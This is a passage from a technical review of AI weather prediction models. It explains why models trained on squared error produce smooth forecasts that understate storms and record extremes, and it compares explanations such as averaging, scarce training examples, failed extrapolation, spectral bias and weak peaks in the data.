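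A forecast's effective resolution depends on how much loss of power the definition allows. Subich and colleagues set the threshold at a loss of 25% of the real power, which GraphCast reaches at about 1,250 km on day 5. Kasteleyn and colleagues set it at 50%. If a model weakens each scale to match its coherence, these thresholds correspond to coherences of 0.87 and 0.71. The 50% threshold gives a finer effective resolution for the same forecast, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

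### Training over several steps

In the second phase of GraphCast's training, the loss covers up to three days. This lowers the error of forecasts several days ahead but also makes them smoother. When the loss covers only six hours, the network averages over the outcomes that are possible six hours ahead. When the loss also covers the third day, it is lowest if the forecast for that day averages over the wider range of outcomes possible by then. The network approaches that average by removing detail as the forecast advances.

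In *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models*, Selz, Allen and colleagues (2026) find that any perfectly trained deterministic model approximately follows such an average. They examine the consequences and limits of this result using forecasts from several models, including four versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours.

Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, tested the effect of training over longer forecasts. They trained an NVIDIA network on single six-hour steps, then fine-tuned it with a squared-error loss over 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 steps, saving a version at each stage. To see whether the later versions contained more information or were just smoother, they built a lagged ensemble from each one, made up of nine forecasts for the same moment that start 12 hours apart. Some start later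 than the central forecast, so the method is useful for comparing models on past weather but not for live forecasting.

As training covered more steps, the RMSE of single temperature forecasts fell substantially. The RMSE of the ensemble average improved much less, as did the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole set of forecasts with the outcome. The forecasts also became more alike, and their spread relative to the error of their average fell each time the training was extended. Brenowitz and colleagues conclude that training over several steps works much like averaging an ensemble, because both lower the error by removing variation.

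In the experiments, the spread of the forecasts depended on the network's internal grid as well as the loss. Versions that compressed the map onto a coarser grid produced forecasts that were more alike.

### Why smooth forecasts score well

Smoothing improves a model's RMSE even when it adds no information about the weather. For realistic forecasts with no skill left, it can lower the RMSE by up to 29%. Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025), in *On the effective resolution of AI weather models*, found that a low effective resolution improves squared-error scores by reducing the double penalty, especially at longer lead times. They propose rescaling the waves to give both models the same effective resolution before comparing them. In their poster, *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models*, this means smoothing ECMWF's control forecast to match the AI model.

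Brenowitz and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES more fairly by averaging each model's forecasts in a lagged ensemble. As single forecasts, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both had lower errors than HRES for pressure patterns and temperature, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. The three models were almost tied when compared as lagged ensembles. Pangu-Weather then had the best CRPS for pressure patterns at many lead times, although GraphCast was clearly better on single forecasts.

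This result seems to conflict with the test by GraphCast's developers, in which GraphCast kept most of its lead after they smoothed both models' forecasts by the best amount. But blurring a single forecast only weakens a misplaced storm, while averaging nine forecasts can also move its centre towards the middle of the possible tracks. GraphCast may have learned to make some of this correction to position, which HRES gains only when its forecasts are averaged. If so, GraphCast's lower RMSE is useful to someone who needs a single best estimate, but it does not show that an ensemble of GraphCast forecasts would be better.

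### Changing only the loss

The strongest evidence that squared error causes the smoothing comes from an experiment in which Subich and colleagues kept GraphCast's design and changed its loss. They began by rewriting the squared error as two terms:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \sum_k \left[(a_k-b_k)^2 + 2\,a_k b_k\,(1-C_k)\right]$$

The first term measures errors in the strength of the waves, and the second measures how badly they line up. Because the forecast's amplitude *a* also appears in the second term, a model can reduce the cost of misplaced waves by weakening them. The adjusted mean squared error (AMSE) removes this incentive:

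$$\mathrm{AMSE} = \sum_k \left[(a_k-b_k)^2 + 2\max(a_k^2,\,b_k^2)\,(1-C_k)\right]$$

Making the forecast waves weaker than the real ones no longer reduces the second term, so the loss is smallest at *a* = *b*, however low the coherence. Suppose the real waves have amplitude 1 and the coherence is 0.6. Weakening the forecast waves from 1 to 0.6 lowers the squared error from 0.80 to 0.64 but raises the AMSE from 0.80 to 0.96. Better coherence still lowers the loss, so the model cannot succeed just by adding random detail. The AMSE also has no settings to tune.

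The team fine-tuned a released version of GraphCast on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021, starting with one-step forecasts and lengthening them in stages to twelve steps. This took about 26 GPU-days, compared with roughly a GPU-year to train a model of similar size from scratch. They tested the fine-tuned model on 2022 weather.

At five days, the original GraphCast had an effective resolution of about 1,250 km, the scale at which its forecast has lost a quarter of the real weather's power. The fine-tuned model had an effective resolution of about 160 km, but this figure uses a different criterion because the model never lost fine detail in the same way. It marks the scale at which long forecasts begin to contain more power than the real weather.

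To test whether extra training alone had sharpened the forecasts, the team repeated the whole fine-tuning schedule with ordinary squared error and again with absolute error. Both models' forecasts stayed too smooth, although absolute error gave somewhat more detail at wavelengths between about 250 and 1,250 km. Since the starting model and the schedule were the same, the change of loss accounts for the difference in sharpness.

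### Stronger storms in the same places

The change made the clearest difference to tropical cyclones. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and the original GraphCast predicts those winds well. The cyclone's strength depends on a much smaller core, which training on squared error smooths out. In forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022, the original model's cyclones were too weak, and this error grew with lead time. The new model's cyclones were about as strong as those in ECMWF's analyses, and it predicted their positions about as accurately as the original model did.

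Five days ahead, both models placed Hurricane Ian, the strongest Atlantic hurricane of 2022, within about 125 km of its actual position on 28 September, but the original model made it unrealistically weak. For winter storm Eunice, which hit north-western Europe in February 2022, the original model's forecast three and a half days ahead was also too weak and smooth, while the new model predicted a stronger storm with sharper winds. With features larger than about 800 km filtered out, the two forecasts showed very similar structures that differed mainly in strength.

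The new loss did not remove all of the error in storm strength, because ECMWF's analyses also make tropical cyclones too weak. Ordinary surface winds are too weak in the analyses as well. At North American weather stations in the winter of 2022, the 98th percentile of observed wind speed was about 11.5 m/s, compared with about 10 m/s in the analyses. The new model's winds closely matched the analyses, while the original model's were even weaker. Changing the loss can remove the error that comes from averaging, but the model still learns any bias in the data.

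For temperature, by contrast, the original GraphCast already produced a realistic range of hot and cold extremes five days ahead, and the new loss hardly changed it. Subich and colleagues' explanation is that surface temperature depends strongly on elevation, which the model receives as a fixed input, so the temperature map keeps its fine detail. Smoothing of small features is therefore a good explanation for why forecast cyclones are too weak, but it is unlikely to explain any failure to predict a heatwave that covers half a continent.

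### What a sharper forecast costs

A forecast can be sharper without being more certain. In the two-cell example, a forecaster who wants to show realistic weather has to put the full storm in A or B and will be wrong half the time. Restoring waves to full strength also raises their squared error, which nearly doubles for waves the model can barely predict. Readers can't see this from the map, because a sharp storm forecast five days ahead looks just as definite as one forecast five hours ahead.

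Subich and colleagues also built lagged ensembles from their models. The table shows the CRPS at five days, where lower is better:

| Model | Geopotential, about 5 km up (m²/s²) | Temperature, about 1.5 km up (K) | Humidity, about 3 km up (g/kg) | Eastward wind, about 1.5 km up (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GraphCast | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Fine-tuned, squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
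| Fine-tuned, absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | **0.499** | **1.313** |
| Fine-tuned, AMSE | **80.5** | **0.653** | 0.510 | 1.341 |

The AMSE model beats the original on three of the four variables, but much of the gain also appears in versions given the same extra training with ordinary losses. The version trained with absolute error is nearly as good as the AMSE model on two variables and better on the other two. The AMSE had a large effect on how realistic each forecast looked and a much smaller effect on how much information the forecasts gave about the coming weather.

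Training with AMSE helped with the drop in spread that Brenowitz and colleagues had found. At longer lead times, the ratio of spread to error was nearly the same for most variables whether the AMSE model was trained on one step or twelve. Training over several steps may therefore reduce spread mainly when the loss function rewards averaging.

In long forecasts, the AMSE model produced too much variation at wavelengths shorter than about 160 km. A version fine-tuned only on single steps was noisier and less accurate, with an effective resolution of about 450 km. For rain, the AMSE model improved the CRPS only slightly at long lead times and made it worse at short ones. Rain is patchy and can't be negative, so a sum of waves describes it poorly. The team had also not tested whether the model behaves better in weather unlike its training data.

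Another loss that treats scales separately shows a similar tradeoff. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) compares a model trained on squared error with one trained on a loss based on wavelets, which are short waves confined to one part of the map. The wavelet loss restored much of the missing power in temperature and humidity at intermediate scales, but the squared-error model generally had a slightly lower RMSE at individual points. The wavelet model generally did better when the score also included forecast values from neighbouring grid points, especially for wind. Including neighbouring points reduces the double penalty because a storm forecast in the next cell still counts as useful.

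### Conditions that favour tornadoes

Global AI models are too coarse to predict a tornado, but forecasters can use their output to find places where one might form. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments*, tested this on ten strong tornadoes in Oklahoma between 2013 and 2025. They ran Pangu-Weather, FuXi and two versions of FengWu one to seven days ahead, calculated eight measures of how favourable the air was for tornadoes, and compared the results with ERA5. The models generally lost extreme values and spatial structure as the lead time grew. At seven days, they almost never identified the areas with the highest K-index, a measure of warm, moist and unstable air.

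One of the measures was the air pressure at which rising surface air would form cloud. High values mean a low cloud base, which favours tornadoes. The researchers scored how well each model found the quarter of the region with the highest values, using the critical success index: hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. One day ahead, the results were:

| Model | RMSE (hPa) | Correlation with ERA5 | Loss of spatial variation | Critical success index |
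|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | **37.8** | **0.924** | 9.7% | 0.351 |
| FengWu V1 | 50.5 | 0.869 | 16.4% | 0.407 |
| FengWu V2 | 56.9 | 0.860 | 18.4% | 0.417 |
| FuXi | 50.3 | 0.882 | **1.0%** | **0.536** |

Pangu-Weather had the lowest RMSE but was the worst at finding the most dangerous areas. In the top tenth of the region, its values were 25 hPa too low one day ahead and 37 hPa too low three days ahead. Sorting by outcome makes any imperfect forecast look too weak at the extremes, so reduced spatial variation is better evidence of smoothing. Under squared error, a model should reduce its variation to match its correlation with the outcome, which would mean a reduction of about 8% for Pangu-Weather and 13 to 14% for the FengWu models. Their actual reductions were slightly larger. FuXi's variation should have fallen by about 12% but fell by only 1%. However, FuXi was trained on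 absolute error, as was Pangu-Weather, so the training loss alone can't explain how much each model smoothed. Luo and colleagues say their comparison does not isolate the effect of the training loss.

The critical success index also favoured models whose values were too high everywhere. The other three models had average biases of about 15 or 16 hPa, which lifted more of the region above the threshold. Pangu-Weather had almost no bias, and it scored poorly partly for that reason. Adding 16 hPa to all its values raised its index from 0.351 to 0.472, ahead of both FengWu models.

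About a day before a tornado on 19 May 2025, the main US physics-based model, GFS, showed a small area that looked like a pool of cold air, slightly too far south and east. The AI models blurred such detail. Seven days ahead, GFS showed no tornado risk in the region. The AI models did show a risk, but predicted its strength and shape poorly.

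## Other reasons why models miss extremes

Several things besides averaging can make a model's forecast of an extreme storm too weak, either alone or together. The training data may contain too few extreme events, or none as strong as the one being forecast. The network may have failed to learn fine detail that was predictable, or the data may understate the peaks.

If averaging causes the shortfall, it should grow with uncertainty and affect cold extremes as well as hot ones, and outcomes should still equal the forecast on average. If any of these patterns is missing, the shortfall needs a further explanation.

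### Too few examples

Ordinary weather heavily outnumbers extremes in the training data, a problem called data imbalance, so the network has few extremes to learn from. The algebra for squared error assumes that a model predicts the correct average for every situation, but in practice the network has to estimate that average, sometimes from a handful of cases.

In the one-in-twenty flood example, suppose the archive holds 20 days that look like tomorrow. There is a 36% chance that none of them brought a flood, and a network that matched their average would then forecast 10 mm instead of 19.5 mm. There is also a 26% chance that two or more did, and the network would then forecast at least 29 mm. Scarce data alone can therefore make forecasts too low or too high. The forecasts become mostly too low if the network makes up for missing examples with what it learned from milder weather.

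Adding similar events to the training data should reduce these errors, but it would not change a forecast that already equals the correct average. The best test is therefore to vary the number of examples while keeping the network, loss and lead time the same.

Evidence from existing models is less direct. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, another early AI weather model, had a cold bias almost exclusively in their hottest predictions. Averaging should also have made the coldest predictions too warm, so the one-sided error suggests another cause. One possible cause is a shortage of recent extreme heat in the training data, which are centred some 25 to 30 years before the forecasts. But the whole climate has warmed since then, so the training data differ from the forecast period in more than the number of hot examples.

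Developers can repeat rare cases during training or give them more weight. If the weights depend only on the starting state, the best forecast is still the conditional mean, which is not true of the outcome-based weights in the flood example.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

A model extrapolates when it correctly forecasts an event stronger than any similar event in its training data. Climate scientists use the term "gray swan" for an extreme that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The equations in a physics-based model don't change when a storm is stronger than any before it, but a neural network is not guaranteed to work beyond the range of its training examples. Unlike averaging, a failure to extrapolate should cap forecasts near the top of that range even when the event is easy to predict.

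*Beyond the record* (2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the average underestimates events chosen because they turned out to be extreme. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, a large comparison, has been read as evidence that AI models fail to extrapolate, but its results could also reflect this selection effect. A cleaner test of extrapolation changes only the training data.

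Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran that test on FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They took ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every global snapshot in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure, so this removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms, along with a quarter of the training data. For comparison, they trained one version on the full data, one on a set that was also a quarter smaller but kept all the strong cyclones, and two on sets that lacked strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained each of the five versions five times from different random initial parameters, and each of the 25 networks took about a week on four GPUs.

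They tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which they treated as Category 5. Some forecasts started a day before the storm's pressure crossed 988 hPa, and others a day after.

The version trained on all the data and the version trained with random removals both forecast the storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them. When it started from a weak storm, it had some skill for about a day, but then the strengthening slowed sharply and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When it started from a strong storm, it forecast weakening. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation was becoming unstable.

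Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by about 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023, shows how misleading such a forecast could be. Almost all forecasts from the two versions whose training data included strong cyclones reached Category 5 pressures, but about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without them showed Lee weakening at first, and pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

This failure did not show up in the usual scores, because all three versions had similar errors for global weather, cyclone tracks and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. A loss of physical consistency did not explain it either. The full version still predicted strong storms, even though wind and pressure in its forecasts were also out of balance within about 200 km of the centre.

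Since the network design, the loss and the amount of data were the same, the missing storms must account for the difference. But removing them may have made the test harsher than a real gray swan would be. FourCastNet's training used two future steps, so the team also had to remove the two snapshots before each snapshot below 988 hPa. As a result, no storm left in the tropical data fell below 988 hPa within the next 12 hours. A network that learned this pattern correctly would also forecast that storms stop intensifying near 988 hPa, so part of the failure may come from a biased sample. This bias less directly explains the failure of forecasts that started below 988 hPa, where the network had no tropical examples at all.

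### Learning from storms elsewhere

The versions trained without strong cyclones from one basin did much better. They forecast strengthening for every test storm in that basin, often with pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones was about as good as the full version.

Both versions still performed worse overall than the full one, and Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. That is plausible for the Western Pacific, which accounted for 51% of the examples removed in the global version, according to the study's 2024 preprint. The North Atlantic accounted for only 9%, so the Atlantic version kept about nine-tenths of the examples. Its weaker performance suggests that some of what FourCastNet learns about cyclones depends on location, although only four of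 the test storms were in the North Atlantic.

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics. Their pressures were similar to those of tropical cyclones, but they were not useful examples because their winds and development were different. They grow from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour.

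Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, looked for the same kind of learning in forecasts of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a previous maximum of 33 mm from 1979 to 2020. They estimate that such rain comes about once in 150 years, but the 90% confidence interval is 38 to 140,000 years.

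GraphCast and AIFS both forecast a peak above 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi predicted the timing and location five days ahead but forecast a peak of only about 25 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately, so the storm was fairly predictable.

The rain was unprecedented for Dubai, but many similar winter storms elsewhere between 20° and 50° north had brought as much or more during the training period. Sun and colleagues call learning from such storms translocation, as opposed to extrapolating from weaker local events.

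To test this explanation, they fine-tuned a trained GraphCast on data from 2008 to 2017, with rainfall capped at 30 mm per 12 hours in all similar storms outside the Dubai area. They left the Dubai data unchanged. The fine-tuned model's forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. The model still predicted the large-scale winds and pressure correctly, and its global scores over 72 test dates in 2024 barely changed.

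The result is strong evidence that rainfall elsewhere affects GraphCast's forecasts for Dubai, but weaker evidence against extrapolation, because the team altered the strong storms instead of removing them. Fine-tuning on data that paired very moist air with falsely low rainfall would also damage a general rule that could have extrapolated.

GraphCast did worse on the heaviest rain that similar storms brought anywhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The top five events from 2020 to 2023 brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, but its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. Its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm, so these events did not require extrapolation. Sun and colleagues point to data imbalance and smoothing as causes, and acknowledge that smoothing could have hidden some ability to extrapolate. Choosing the events for their high rainfall probably accounts for some of the shortfall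 too.

### Slow learning of fine detail

FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead. The event was equally rare in both cases, so a lack of examples can't explain the difference. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak five-day forecast mainly to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns before fine detail. They use the term broadly, counting the double penalty and the low predictability of small features among its causes. In its narrower sense, spectral bias comes from how training proceeds, so it should leave errors in fine detail even where nothing is uncertain. Averaging over possible outcomes should instead weaken forecasts more at longer lead times, as happened with FuXi.

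The usual theory divides a network's error into components, each of which shrinks at its own rate *λ* over training time *t*:

$$e_\lambda(t) = e_\lambda(0)\,\exp(-\lambda t)$$

*Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) argues that these rates fall steeply for finer waves. In turbulence whose largest features are 10,000 times the size of its smallest, the learning times would differ by a factor of about 100 million. More data would not help with waves whose rate is effectively zero. *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models* (Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh, 2023) goes further, arguing that any deep-learning design learns the large scales and ignores the small ones completely. That claim is too strong, since GraphCast recovered most of its fine detail after a change to its loss but not its design.

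The best way to isolate spectral bias is to train a network on a problem with only one right answer, so there is nothing to average. In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) did this with the Poisson equation, −*u*″ = *f*, which has one solution *u* for each input *f* when *u* is zero at both ends. They trained five kinds of model on squared error and measured the remaining error at each wavenumber.

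A simple linear model learns each wave at a rate equal to that wave's variance in the training inputs. With smooth inputs, the variance of the *k*th wave falls as 1/*k*⁴, so the tenth wave has one ten-thousandth of the first wave's variance and takes 10,000 times as long to learn. When all waves had equal variance, a deep linear network learned the solution almost to the limit of computer precision. A shortage of fine detail in the data can therefore by itself slow learning.

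Ordinary nonlinear networks still had some error with both kinds of input, and its size was about the same at nearly every scale. Because the true solution has little fine detail, this error was much larger than the solution itself at high wavenumbers, even though the networks had not learned those waves more slowly. The experiment shows that fine-scale errors can persist even when there is no uncertainty. But these networks' outputs had too much fine detail, whereas most deterministic weather forecasts have too little. The output of a model designed to leave out the finest waves did lack them.

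Among weather models, the clearest candidate for a learning failure is Pangu-Weather, which loses detail on the first day, when that detail is still predictable. Averaging better explains smoothing that grows with lead time. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports this progressive blurring in GraphCast and in NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, but not in the probabilistically trained FourCastNet 3. The cause is less clear for GraphCast's rainfall, which already lacks fine detail one day ahead and gets only slightly worse by day ten. Small-scale rain is uncertain even at one day, so averaging could also explain the missing detail.

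### Training data with weak peaks

A network can learn its training data perfectly and still forecast weak storms if the storms in the data are too weak. ERA5's coarse grid misses the highest winds and lowest pressures of tropical cyclones, so Sun and colleagues had to define Category 5 by ERA5's range of pressures. They found 20 such storms in six years, or about three a year, compared with a real-world average of five to seven Category 5 storms a year. According to their *Supporting Information* (2025), one of the 20 never existed and was produced by mistake by the physics-based model behind ERA5.

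If the training data understate extremes, forecasts should match those data but fall short of independent observations, even at the shortest lead times and with any loss function. Averaging under squared error, by contrast, makes forecast extremes weaker than those in the training data. The most direct way to test whether the training data are the cause is to add observed peaks to them and see whether the shortfall disappears.

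Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained WeatherNext Cyclones, a probabilistic model from Google, on about 20 terabytes of global analyses and about 10 megabytes of records from nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. They kept the 0.25° grid. For each cyclone, they assigned the observed maximum wind to every grid point within 120 km of the centre and trained the network to predict that value there.

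Three days ahead, the new model's average error in maximum wind was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, NOAA's specialised high-resolution hurricane model. GenCast, an earlier probabilistic model trained only on the coarse analyses, forecast winds that were systematically too weak. Alet and colleagues corrected GenCast's winds with a formula based on central pressure, but the new model's CRPS for storm strength was still less than half of GenCast's at many lead times. The new model was also larger and had a different design, so that comparison alone does not show how much the training data mattered. Alet and colleagues also tested leaving out the cyclone records, and concluded that the model had to be trained on them to avoid forecasting storms as too weak.

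This likely explains why storms are weak in ECMWF's AI ensemble, which learns from analyses even though it is not trained on squared error. It also suggests that the 0.25° grid is less of an obstacle than it seemed. A network can predict a cyclone's peak wind from coarse data on its surroundings if the training data include the observed peak.

### Signs and remedies

| Cause | Telltale sign | Remedy |
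|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Shortfall grows with uncertainty, but outcomes still average to the forecast | A different loss or a probabilistic model |
| Too few examples | Errors shrink when training includes more similar events | More examples, or more weight on them |
| Failed extrapolation | Forecasts stall near the strongest similar event in training | Stronger events from physics-based simulations |
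| Slow learning of detail | Fine-scale errors remain where the outcome is certain | Staged training, a different design or a loss that emphasises fine scales |
| Weak peaks in the data | Forecasts match the training data but not observations | Observed peaks in the training data |

If the training data understate peaks, changing the loss will not fix the problem, because the model would still learn to match values that are too low. Giving extra weight to strong cyclones can help a network learn from a few examples, but Sun and colleagues note that it will not help if the training data contain none. They suggest using physics-based models to simulate stronger storms and adding those to the training data, though the storms would have to fit realistically into the surrounding global weather.

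## Judging forecasts of record-breaking weather

Sun and colleagues tested extrapolation directly by removing the strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, but the method takes a lot of computing and they tried it on only one model. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in April 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and three colleagues instead tested already trained models on weather more extreme than any in the training period.

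A value in 2020 counted as a record if it was above the highest temperature or wind speed, or below the lowest temperature, in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same land grid cell and calendar month. Twice-daily checks of 244,450 cells outside Antarctica found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one temperature in 1,100 was a heat record. The number of separate events is much smaller, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for days.

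Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather all had lower wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in short forecasts and shrank beyond five days.

The AI models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number. When a record was broken, the AI forecasts were usually too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather beat the old record. HRES's error barely changed with the margin for cold records, and HRES understated heat and wind records only mildly.

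Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking in 2018, in each season and in most climate zones. It also held when they kept only the largest record per cell and month, and when they replaced calendar months with a moving 31-day window.

### The argument for an extrapolation failure

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current AI models have a "structural extrapolation problem". Their argument has five premises:

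1. Every record lies outside the range of the training data for its place and month.
2. Neural networks often fail outside the range of their training data, as researchers have found with images, proteins and language.
3. The AI models beat HRES on ordinary weather and lose to it on records, even though different physical processes cause records in different regions.
4. Their errors grow with the margin, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data.
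5. HRES solves physical equations that still hold beyond the record, and it shows much less of this error.

The first premise is true but weaker than it looks, because GraphCast applies the same parameters to every cell and month. A temperature that is new for a cell in April may be ordinary there in July, or in April a few hundred kilometres to the south. The Dubai storm showed that GraphCast can use rainfall data from other places.

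Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of GraphCast on the 2020 records. The first was trained on data up to 2019. The second was an operational version that Google DeepMind had fine-tuned on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year. The operational version was also less accurate than HRES on those records, and its errors grew with the margin in the same way. The fine-tuning may have been too brief for the model to learn much from the records, but a cap at the edge of the training data is a poor explanation for errors on events the model had trained on.

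The second premise makes a failure plausible, and the cyclone experiment shows that one can happen when the training data contain no comparable storm. Whether one happened here depends on the other three premises and on whether averaging could produce the same pattern.

### What averaging alone would produce

In the Gaussian model used earlier, the conditional-mean forecasts made before an outcome *y* average *r*²*y*. The average shortfall, (1 − *r*²)*y*, therefore grows in proportion to the outcome, even though these forecasts have no upper limit and no extrapolation error.

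It remains to explain why HRES does better on records. Take an AI model that forecasts the conditional mean, with a correlation of 0.9 between its forecasts and the weather. Compare it with a physics-based model whose forecasts vary as much as the weather and whose overall RMSE is 10% larger. In the Gaussian model, that RMSE implies a correlation of about 0.885. If the old record is 3 standard deviations above normal, the errors are:

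| | AI model (conditional mean) | Physics-based model |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE over all weather | **0.44** | 0.48 |
| Average shortfall when the outcome is 3 | 0.57 | **0.34** |
| RMSE when the outcome is 3 | 0.69 | **0.58** |
| Average shortfall when the outcome is 4 | 0.76 | **0.46** |
| RMSE when the outcome is 4 | 0.86 | **0.65** |

The AI model is more accurate overall but less accurate on records, and its disadvantage grows with the margin by which the record is broken. Premises 3 to 5 describe the same pattern. This calculation does not involve training data.

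The calculation depends on HRES being nearly as well correlated with the weather as the AI model is. If HRES were only a random draw from the correct predictive distribution, its correlation would be 0.81, its average shortfall would equal the AI model's, and its RMSE on records would be larger. So realistic variability alone isn't enough to explain a physics-based forecast's success on records, and the forecast also has to put the extremes in roughly the right places.

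With a hard cap at the old record, each extra degree of heat adds a full degree to the shortfall, compared with only 0.19 degrees under averaging at a correlation of 0.9. A cap should also produce a kink at the record, with little shortfall just below it, whereas averaging affects near-records almost as much as records. Zhang and colleagues' plots of error against margin start at the record, so they cannot show whether there is a kink.

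The effect of lead time is the best evidence that averaging is not the only cause. At a correlation of 0.99, closer to a next-day forecast, the same calculation puts the AI model slightly ahead on records too. But Zhang and colleagues found that HRES's advantage was largest in these short forecasts. A failure to extrapolate would explain that, and so would predictable detail that the network had failed to learn, or training data whose peaks were too weak.

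The reference data may contribute too. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues selected records from ERA5 and scored the AI models against ERA5, but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analyses. The same heat and cold records were slightly less extreme in those analyses, which made them easier for HRES to predict. However, the AI models had the advantage of starting from ERA5 states that used observations up to nine hours into the future, compared with three hours for HRES.

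They also ran the operational AI models and scored all the models against the operational analyses, and HRES still scored best. But those analyses contain 338,235 wind records for 2020, more than six times as many as ERA5, possibly because of their finer grid. A model that had learned ERA5's winds perfectly would miss many of these records.

### How always forecasting an extreme can win

Scoring forecasts only on days that broke a record creates the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose a town's July record is 38 °C. On 90 of 100 days the temperature is certain to be 30 °C. On the other 10 it is equally likely to be 30 or 40 °C, and 5 of them break the record. A skilled forecaster recognises the 10 risky days and forecasts the mean, 35 °C, for them. An alarmist forecasts 40 °C every day, and a third forecaster always forecasts 30 °C.

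| Forecaster | MSE over all 100 days | MSE on the 5 record days |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | **2.5** | 25 |
| Always 40 °C | 95 | **0** |
| Always 30 °C | 5 | 100 |

A forecaster who predicts a record every day scores perfectly on record days but is useless for planning. *Forecaster's Dilemma* simulates a milder exaggeration, adding 2.5 standard deviations to every best possible forecast. With two-thirds of the variance unpredictable, this raises the overall mean squared error (MSE) from 0.67 to 6.96 but lowers the MSE on the highest 5% of outcomes from 2.12 to 1.61.

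The problem shrinks when the weather is more predictable, and in that simulation the exaggerator then scores worse even on the extremes. But a milder exaggeration can still improve the score on extremes. At a correlation of 0.9, adding half a standard deviation to every perfect forecast would cut the MSE on the top 5% from 0.31 to 0.17 but raise the overall MSE from 0.19 to 0.44.

HRES forecasts aren't exaggerated in this way, because nobody adjusts the model to win such a contest. But they vary more than a conditional mean does. That variability helps HRES catch more records and also produces more false alarms, so a score that ignores false alarms measures only the benefit.

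### The second test

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the dilemma and say that the error on observed records should not be the only criterion. They first note that overall errors are similar in size for all the models. This similarity rules out gross exaggeration, but not the advantage from ordinary variability.

Their precision and recall curves are a better test. Precision is the share of forecast records that occur, and recall is the share of actual records that the model forecast. To trace a curve, they raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by up to 1.5 times their usual spread and recalculated both measures. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall for all three kinds of record and at every lead time. This test counts false alarms, and raising the forecasts partly offsets a model's tendency to understate extremes. However, for the main curves, they again scored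 HRES against its own analyses and GraphCast against ERA5.

Finally, they selected cases by forecast instead of by outcome, as Tichy also recommends when checking for bias. In the cases where HRES and the operational GraphCast both forecast a record, HRES again had smaller errors.

Averaging explains this result less easily than the first. If GraphCast's forecast were the correct mean given the information in both forecasts, it would have the lower expected squared error in any set of cases chosen by looking at the forecasts. HRES had the lower error, so GraphCast's forecast was not that mean, at least in these cases. This could happen without GraphCast failing to extrapolate. HRES may have contained information that GraphCast lacked, or it may have benefited from being scored against analyses made with its own model.

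The second test addresses the objection that the method rewards exaggeration, but only for the small set of cases in which both models forecast a record. It leaves out every record that either model missed and every false alarm that only HRES raised, so it can't show which model gives better warnings of records.

### An earlier comparison with a different result

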